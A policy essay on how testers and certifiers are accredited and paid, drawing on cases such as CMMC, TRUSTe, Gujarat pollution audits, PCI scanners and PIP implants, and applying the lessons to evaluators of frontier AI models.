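Accreditors follow ISO/IEC 17011, so the steps are similar in most fields. A laboratory that wants to test the safety plugs on hair dryers would go through them roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory applies for a stated scope, such as the immersion test in UL 859 at one address. The accreditor checks that it has assessors who understand the test.
2. The assessors read the laboratory's documents, including its procedures, staff training records and calibration records for its meters. They also look for rules that stop the sales staff from putting pressure on the testers.
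3. They visit and watch staff carry out a test. The written procedure may say to immerse the dryer both switched on and switched off, but a technician in a hurry may do only one.
4. The laboratory tests the same kind of sample as other laboratories, and the organiser compares their results.
5. The laboratory corrects any problems, and someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to accredit it.
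6. The accreditor keeps checking. A cycle lasts up to five years, with visits no more than two years apart.
7. If the work gets worse, the accreditor can suspend the accreditation, remove some tests from its scope, or withdraw it altogether.

The comparison in step 4 usually produces a score, z = (x − X)/s, where x is the laboratory's reading, X is the accepted value, and s is the spread expected among competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score of −3 or below, or 3 or above, requires action.

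Suppose a plug actually trips at 5.0 milliamperes, s is 0.2, and the laboratory reports 4.4. The laboratory's score is −3. If its meter always reads 0.6 milliamperes too low, it would record 5.9 for a plug that trips at 6.5, and pass it even though the limit is 6.

Steps 3 and 4 are the most informative, because a laboratory can prepare good documents without being good at testing. They are also the hardest to transfer to AI evaluation, where there is often no accepted value to compare results with. One option is to plant a known fault in a model, give the model to several evaluators, and see which of them find the fault. This would at least identify evaluators who miss faults of that kind.

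### How MET Laboratories got onto a closed list

When OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began issuing rules in the early 1970s, some named UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory with roots in fire insurance, as acceptable testers of equipment. A competitor that was just as good had no working procedure for proving it to the agency. MET Laboratories, a smaller company in Baltimore, challenged this in court, which led OSHA to write a new rule.

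The 1988 rule replaced the two names with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. A laboratory must have suitable equipment and staff, inspect factories, control the use of its mark, and have a fair way to handle complaints. It must also be independent of the companies that make or buy the products. OSHA examines each application, publishes its preliminary finding for comment, and recognises the laboratory only for particular test standards and sites.

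UL and Factory Mutual were temporarily recognised for five years, after which they too had to qualify. In 1989, MET became the first laboratory recognised under the new procedure. About 20 organisations are recognised today.

Opening the list created a risk, because manufacturers can now choose between laboratories, and the European computer-security schemes showed that this can reward leniency. OSHA guards against this with its own audits, so the system depends on the agency having enough staff to do them. The old list was no safer, since a laboratory named in a regulation is very hard to remove. A law on AI that named one or two well-known evaluators would make them just as hard to remove, putting any good evaluator that started later at a disadvantage.

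### Defence contractors and the end of self-assessment

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data about a weapon. The think tank CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) explains that these companies have had to follow NIST's security standard since 2017, but that the government largely relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2022, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

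In 2020 the department had already begun a programme to check such claims, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It simplified the programme after companies complained about the cost and complexity, and the final version dates from October 2024. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 has 110, and companies with defence-related sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24, and government staff do the assessment.

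| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments become a condition of contracts | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Many Level 2 contractors need an outside assessment | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Level 3 assessments begin | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | The programme covers all relevant contracts | Suspended |

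GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how several bodies share the job of approving assessors. The Cyber AB, a private organisation, approves assessment firms under an unpaid contract with the department. It can approve a firm only after a government team has checked that the firm's own computers meet the Level 2 requirements. Individual assessors get their certificates from a separate body, which was a subsidiary of The Cyber AB until ISACA, a professional association, took over the role.

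By December 2025, The Cyber AB had approved 92 firms. Another 14 had passed the government's check and were waiting for approval, and 14 more were waiting for the check. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead a team.

Some of the approvals had not followed the rules. In January 2025, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported on them in *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity*. According to ExecutiveGov, the auditors reviewed 11 of the 48 firms approved by September 2023 and found that two had never signed the required agreement and code of conduct. The audit's recommendations suggest weaknesses in other checks too. DoD OIG asked The Cyber AB to confirm that each firm's quality control lead was certified and that its assessors worked there, and to revoke the approval of any firm that could not prove this.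 It also asked for a formal process for renewing approvals.

Signatures and employment records are among the easiest things to check, so the lapses raise doubts about how well the approver checked anything harder. They don't show that the 11 firms did poor assessments.

### The suspension in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II and all later phases, four months before Phase II was due to begin. The department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the cost to small businesses as the main reason. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November.

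The cost argument is weaker than it looks. CSIS reports that the Pentagon expected a small company's first outside assessment to cost about $102,000, including preparation, with roughly $31,000 of that going to the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. Much of the difference is the cost of security that contractors should have had since 2017. Self-assessment had let some companies put off this expense, which outside certification would have exposed.

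Contractors' responses support this. The department received 997 responses to its request for comments, 509 of them from the defence industry. According to the security company Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needed protection. Some also objected to assessment fees. But part of the burden does come from the programme, because large contractors have been demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that do not currently handle sensitive information.

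GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that enough of them could undermine the programme. The suspension has had an effect similar to waiving the requirement for every contractor at once. On 3 September, according to MeriTalk, a memo told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as open tenders.

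Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme has since set out short- and medium-term changes. Hive Systems says that these include clearer guidance for assessors and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase II, but that none had been approved by the end of October.

### Working out the queue

Estimates of how many companies need an outside assessment vary widely, and many come from companies that sell help with CMMC. CyberSheath puts the number at 118,000. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) puts it at 76,598 as of about six months before the November deadline. The calculation here uses the lower figure, which makes the queue look shorter.

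A certificate lasts three years, so to keep all 76,598 companies certified, assessors would have to complete about 2,128 assessments a month (76,598 ÷ 36). The rollout was also meant to take three years, so they would have needed to work at roughly this rate from the beginning.

The supply would be 580 assessments a month if each of the 290 lead assessors worked with one colleague and each pair completed two a month. At that rate, certifying the 75,556 companies still without a certificate would take about 11 years, even if certificates never expired. But they expire after three years, and renewals would then take up all the assessors' time, so the number of valid certificates would never rise above 580 × 36, or 20,880.

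ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* gives a much higher estimate of capacity, at 1,496 assessments, apparently for a single month. It says companies used only 8 per cent of that capacity, which is about 120 assessments. The table applies the same calculation to each rate.

| Assumption | Assessments a month | Most certificates valid at once | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use, from ISI Defense's figures | 120 | 4,320 | 6% |
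| 290 pairs, two assessments each | 580 | 20,880 | 27% |
| Full capacity, according to ISI Defense | 1,496 | 53,856 | 70% |
| Rate needed | 2,128 | 76,598 | 100% |

ISI Defense argues that the number of assessors is only part of the problem. It says most contractors are not ready, so assessors spend their time giving advice and running practice assessments. ISI sells help with getting ready, but other figures support its estimate of the pace of certification. CyberSheath counted 431 certificates around the time Phase I began, and Infonaligy counted 1,042 about six months later, an increase of roughly 100 a month.

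This is hard to reconcile with CyberSheath's statement that assessment firms were booking six to nine months ahead. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) also reports that experts blame a shortage of assessment firms for long waits and high costs. Both accounts could be true if contractors were booking well ahead to give themselves time to prepare. In that case, extra assessors would have made little difference in early 2026. The shortage would have appeared later, once most contractors were ready, and even ISI's full capacity would then have left 30 per cent of them without a certificate.

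Assessment firms had little reason to expand early. At $31,000 each, 1,042 assessments bring in about $32 million, or about $350,000 for each of the 92 firms over the life of the programme. Larger clients pay more, but this is a small return for a firm that must first hire experienced assessors and secure its own network. The suspension has probably weakened the incentive to expand further. Firms that invested because they expected the November date to hold lost much of their expected business, and they may wait for firmer commitments next time.

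### Stricter approval for Europe's device testers

In the European Union, private organizations have to assess most medium- and high-risk medical devices before the devices go on sale. These organizations are called notified bodies because the national authority that approves them notifies the European Commission. There were around 80 in the early 2010s. Governments then supervised them more strictly, partly in response to a scandal over faulty breast implants, and some notified bodies gave up the work or lost approval to do part of it.

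A 2017 regulation went further by requiring every notified body, including those with decades of experience, to apply again and show that it had enough clinical and technical experts of its own. Assessors from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in examining each one, which made it harder for a lenient country to approve a weak body. It also made approval slow. The first notified body qualified in January 2019, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021.

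That date was a year late, which the EU attributed to the pandemic. The next delay was more clearly due to limited capacity. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024 and needed replacing. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, so hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

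In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September to get the extra time. The condition was sensible because it helped companies stuck in the queue without rewarding those that had not joined it. By 2025 the number of approved bodies had grown to about 50.

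As with CMMC, the testers were only one cause of the delay. Many applications were incomplete, and manufacturers had put off applying. But the EU made the shortage of testers worse by re-examining all of them in the same years that it asked them to reassess the devices. It could have approved the testers first and begun the manufacturers' compliance period once enough testers had qualified.

### Who should approve the testers

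The main candidates for approving testers are a private accreditor, a government agency, a licensing authority and the owner of the scheme. In practice, these categories overlap. UKAS, for example, is a private company, but the British government appointed it as the national accreditor.

| Approver | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accreditor | UKAS | Established procedures, with recognition abroad | Can be slow to adapt to a new field |
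| Government agency | OSHA | Legal authority and no stake in selling certificates | Depends on public budgets and specialist staff |
| Licensing authority | European governments under ITSEC | A tester that loses its licence cannot work | The authority may be reluctant to withdraw one |
| Scheme owner | PCI Security Standards Council | Knows the standard and can act quickly | Has to admit that its own testers failed |

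PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, compared 11 schemes in fields such as aviation, health and cybersecurity. It found that formal third-party accreditation gave high assurance but adapted less easily to fast-changing markets, because it involved more parties and more specific rules. Schemes that combined self-assessment with outside checks were less burdensome. The study is useful, but it was based on seven weeks of desk research, and it uses "accreditation" for approving products as well as testers. In most of the 11 schemes, the body granting approval also wrote at least part of the standard.

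For a new kind of test, the scheme's owner can probably approve testers soonest, since nobody else yet knows the method. But it may keep weak testers to protect its reputation or income. The card industry's experience with lax scanning companies shows why somebody outside the scheme should check the owner's decisions.

Licences look stronger because losing one ends a tester's business, but that can also make officials hesitate to revoke one. Anderson reports that no ITSEC laboratory lost its licence, and this hesitation may be why. State registers of AI auditors are a lighter form of licensing, and a register that only records auditors' names doesn't show whether they are competent.

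In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) draw on seven American compliance regimes and on interviews to compare ways of checking how well AI developers protect their systems from theft and misuse. They judge that rules enforced by a government agency would achieve the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry. Certification run by an industry group would be easier for developers but have weaker standards and fewer participants. They place a scheme based on federal purchasing between the two.

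CMMC is a purchasing scheme, and its suspension suggests a weakness in that middle option. The department wanted secure suppliers, but it also wanted more suppliers and faster production. When these aims conflicted, it could drop the outside assessments without asking Congress. An agency enforcing a law can also delay, as the EU did, but the EU had to pass an amendment in public to do so.

### A low bar or a high one

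If approval is too easy, weak testers get in and can undercut careful ones on price. If it is too hard, companies wait for the few testers that qualify, and those testers have little competition. In the second part of its study of other fields, CDEI calls for requirements that ensure quality and impartiality without shutting out new firms, which may bring better methods. It also recommends removing certifiers that perform badly. This advice is reasonable, but CDEI does not say how strict the requirements should be.

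A lead assessor for CMMC needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, along with a suitable qualification. These requirements are defensible in a field with thousands of experienced auditors, but they help explain why there were only 290 lead assessors. A similar rule in AI evaluation might exclude some of the people who invented the tests, while admitting an auditor with a long career but no experience of frontier models. A practical test of skill would be fairer to newcomers and probably a better guide to who can do the work.

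An approver can also start by approving testers for a narrow scope. A small company that is good at testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks could gain approval for that alone, without having to employ biologists. CMMC also lets a firm begin work with an initial authorisation and gives it 27 months to achieve full accreditation. This gets testers into the market sooner, but only makes sense if somebody checks their early work closely. The inspector general's audit suggests that even the initial paperwork was not always checked closely.

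The people running a scheme can shorten the queue without lowering their standards. They can start with the companies whose failure would do the most harm, and base later deadlines on how many assessments testers complete each month. They should also publish how many companies are ready for assessment, because a long waiting list and a lack of prepared applicants need different remedies.

The numbers would be much smaller for frontier AI, since there are only a few frontier developers. But they release new models every few months, and each release could need tests in several specialist fields. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each model needs three specialist assessments lasting six weeks. That is 72 assessments, or 432 team-weeks, a year. If each team works 45 weeks a year, ten teams would be just enough, as long as the releases were evenly spaced. If all six developers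 released a model in the same month, they would need 18 teams at once, or some would have to wait.

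## Paying for the test without buying the result

Approved testers get most of their income from the companies they test. A tester that fails a client may lose next year's fee, while a lenient one may gain a customer. Common Criteria laboratories face this pressure, as do most certifiers of websites, factories and medical devices. The best evidence on how much it matters and what reduces it comes from pollution auditors in India, but website privacy seals are a simpler example.

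### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit that let websites display its privacy seal. The companies behind it hoped that a private seal would spare them new rules from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. By January 2006 it had certified 1,554 sites, and a seal cost up to $7,999 a year.

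Edelman tested whether the seal gave visitors useful information. The seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If untrustworthy sites are more likely to have it, visitors should trust a site less when they see the seal.

To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the seals' membership lists.

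| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, against 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy ones, so the seal was not a sign that a site could be trusted. One certified site, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there received 485 messages a week. Another belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver.

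Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test, and their owners may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The TRUSTe sites still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah had left the programme. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's best point is that SiteAdvisor measured things the seal did not cover. The seal's rules did not restrict how many emails a site sent or what its downloads contained, so some of the 50 sites may have kept every rule. In that case the seal had a coverage gap, and the certificates were not false passes. Either way, visitors were misled if they took the seal as a general sign of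 honesty, as Edelman thinks they did.

He attributes the result to adverse selection. A dishonest site can gain a lot by looking honest, so a seal that is easy to get will attract dishonest sites. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising not to.

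The fee cannot be the whole explanation, because BBBOnLine charged its members nearly as much. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Its members look better in the table, but with only three failures the difference could be due to chance, and it disappears among sites with forms or downloads. The extra checking also created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates at the time of Edelman's study, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Like the British c:cure scheme, it attracted few customers for a stricter certificate while an easier one was available.

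Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal lasted because visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, and because its early members, such as Microsoft, had good reputations. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of those certified in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later, so the trend is only approximate.

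### A thousand missing reviews

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008. In November 2014, the FTC brought a case alleging that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every member each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of certifying bad sites. Clients' privacy policies had described TRUSTe as "an independent, non-profit organization". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges TRUSTe's certified privacy seals misled consumers*, TRUSTe recertified some clients who had not corrected this description after it became a for-profit company.

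The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe's chief executive wrote on the company blog that it regretted not living up to "our own standards". PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports the company's defence that it had missed fewer than 10 per cent of the reviews due. The clients concerned had contracts lasting several years, and TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year. Even on this account, the reviews TRUSTe skipped were of clients that had already committed to paying.

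The final order required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, stop misdescribing its certification process and corporate status, and, for ten years, keep detailed records of its work under a children's privacy law (FTC, 2015). The payment comes to less than $200 per missed review, which is small compared with the price of a seal. The publicity and record-keeping probably had more effect than the payment. The order also shows the limits of this kind of enforcement, because the FTC could punish TRUSTe for breaking a promise about annual checks, but a certifier that promised very little would have had less to fear.

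### Official rules for privacy certificates

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gave privacy certificates a firmer basis. Article 42 lets companies have particular uses of personal data certified against criteria approved by a data protection authority or the authorities' joint European board. Article 43 requires certifiers to be accredited. A certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the company's responsibility to obey the law.

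The first schemes took four years to appear. Luxembourg adopted a national one in May 2022, and that October the European board approved Europrivacy as the first seal valid across the EU. Uptake has been small compared with the roughly 97,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. One reason may be that a GDPR certificate takes a lot of work and still leaves the company open to investigation.

ISO/IEC 27701, published in 2019, covers how an organisation manages personal data. A company originally needed ISO/IEC 27001 as well, but the October 2025 edition can stand alone. It does not prove GDPR compliance, though suppliers sometimes present it that way. It is a management-system standard, whereas Article 43 of the GDPR calls for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers the certification of products, processes and services.

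Asia-Pacific governments endorsed another system, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, in 2011 for companies that send personal data between countries. TRUSTe became the first approved certifier in 2013, only months after the period when, according to the FTC's complaint, it missed reviews. The system had only dozens of certified companies for most of its first decade. A wider group of governments launched a global version in June 2025.

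These schemes have published criteria and some outside control over certifiers, which the early TRUSTe lacked. But the applicant still normally chooses and pays the certifier.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

Gujarat, in western India, has heavy industry and some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

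The board, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strict safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a plant could not use the same audit firm for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But taking and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant, while plants said they paid about 24,000 on average. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

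Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the board. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them moved to a new system in 2009, and the other 240 stayed on the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
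2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

For the last of these, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings varied. If an auditor reports 140, the back-check finds 200 and the standard deviation is 100, the score is (140 − 200)/100, or −0.6. A perfect match scores zero. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. They paid the least accurate quarter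 of auditors 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants on the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollution at plants under each system.

| Final season of the trial | Old system | New system |
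|---|---|---|
| Particulates: auditor's reading was just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: back-check was in that range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditor wrongly reported that the plant was within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were over it. The cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that auditors made figures up, because a figure there makes a plant legal without looking suspiciously clean. The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false passes, but the 39 per cent in the table indicates that it did not make auditors completely honest.

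Better auditors might have been more willing to join the new system, which would have made it look more effective than it was. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system. Their skills and staff were the same under both, so the different incentives probably explain the gap.

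Plants on the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network the researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the board punished violations, because an accurate report mattered most to plants that expected the board to act on it. The board warned of closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

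About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the new system did not reliably reduce that share. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers and auditors might start to collude if they worked alongside each other for longer. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these estimates tentative.

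### Four changes in one package

Every plant on the new system got every part of it, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher fees without back-checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

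The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants on the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors on the old system also became more accurate after one of their clients had a back-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

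The board approved the reforms in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that helped fund the research. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose. The plants pay for audits again, but at a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for its own audit as long as it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

India adopted national environmental audit rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar those with financial, family or past consulting links to the project. A commentary, Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, argues that the country still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts work together, random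 assignment alone could disappoint. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in New Delhi, told Down To Earth that audit findings have rarely been public in three decades and that much of the information therefore goes unused.

### Six scanners and a deliberately broken shop

Online shops that take cards under PCI DSS must pass regular scans of their websites, and they can choose which scanning company to hire. eWEEK's *Security Experts* reports that in 2007 Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, one of the approved companies, said some customers wanted to argue about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass. He said WhiteHat sent them to a competitor it thought would pass them.

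In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested security-scanning companies by building a working online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. The rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. They hired six scanning services, four of them approved by the PCI council. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws the company required them to fix and asked for another scan, until they had a certificate.

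| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. For example, none detected that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's equipment and gave the same results for a sixth of the price.

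Some of these failures happened because the flaws were hard to find. All of the scanners missed two login forms that would let an attacker run commands on the shop's database. Four general website scanners, which do not issue certificates, mostly missed such flaws too. Leniency better explains the cases where a company found a flaw and passed the shop anyway. All six companies detected that the database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Scanner 1 passed the shop with seven of the flaws it had reported still unfixed.

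The experiment did not vary who paid, so it cannot prove that competition for customers caused the leniency. It does show that approving testers in advance was not enough. The council makes applicants scan a test site before it approves them, but the approved companies still broke its guidelines. A company has a stronger reason to be thorough when the council is testing it than when a shop is paying for a pass.

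Rahaman and colleagues then ran a light scan of 1,203 real shops and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan but could not check this. The most common flaw, a missing check on scripts loaded from other sites, affected 63 per cent of the shops, and only one of the six scanners had detected it.

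### Breast implants and the certifier's duties

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to sell in the EU. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced each visit beforehand. It did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

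Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take every step necessary to find out. The court left national courts to decide on compensation, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

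In the French cases, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In May 2021 an appeal court in Paris found the certifier negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that it was a victim of the fraud and had done what the rules required.

PIP paid for its certification, as manufacturers normally do, but nobody has shown that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient. The rules required little of certifiers. Under the Court of Justice's test, a certifier has to investigate once it has a warning, which gives it some reason not to look for one. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices partly addressed this by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson adds that Europe introduced closer monitoring of devices after they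 go on sale, including plans for a public database of incidents.

Some laboratories still issue reports without doing real testing. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration warned device makers that some outside laboratories were inventing results or copying them from other studies. In May 2025 it told two Chinese laboratories that it would reject all their study data until they dealt with falsified or otherwise invalid results. The regulator could catch this partly because it receives reports from many manufacturers and can compare them. A single customer would see only its own report, which might look normal.

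### Which remedies have been tested

Of the remedies that people propose for payment conflicts, only the Gujarat package has strong experimental support.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Randomised trial, as part of the package | Needs several testers able to do the same work |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Randomised trial, as part of the package | Somebody has to set a fee that covers proper testing |
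| Back-checks | Randomised trial, as part of the package, plus weaker evidence that they work alone | Checkers and testers may collude |
| Pay for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when it began | Needs a trustworthy second result |
| Liability | Court cases | Slow, and courts disagree about a certifier's duties |
| Rotation | Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years and was still corrupt | The next tester also wants to be hired |
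| Published failures | A pilot in another Indian state | Exposes the company more than its tester |

Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for auditor rotation in 2002, when Congress was reforming company audits, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation might help when an auditor has grown too close to a client, but it does little about a client who shops for leniency, because the client can look for another lenient auditor every three years.

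The pilot on published failures was in Maharashtra, which began publicly rating large plants from one to five stars in 2017. J-PAL reports that rated plants were more likely to receive a formal legal notice from the regulator. This is some evidence that publication can make regulators act, but it is little evidence about auditors. Edelman wanted certifiers to publish complaints about their members. TRUSTe did post reports on the complaints it received, so published reports probably need enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the certifier handled the complaints well.

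Edelman also proposed making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. Liability could deter carelessness, and victims need some way to claim compensation. However, the Paris ruling came eleven years after the discovery of PIP's fraud, and the certifier's staff and procedures might have changed completely by then. A certifier can also protect itself in its terms, as TRUSTe did by telling visitors that they could not rely on its certifications.

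Some evidence from outside India also suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Unlike the Gujarat trial, the study was not an experiment, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond cheap audits and weak regulators.

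An AI scheme could copy much of the package. Frontier developers would pay fixed fees into a pool, and the pool's managers would pick at random from the evaluators approved for each kind of test. Random selection is harder here than in Gujarat, because perhaps only two or three teams can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some may have worked for the developer before. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is costly, which would suit AI evaluation because evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems.

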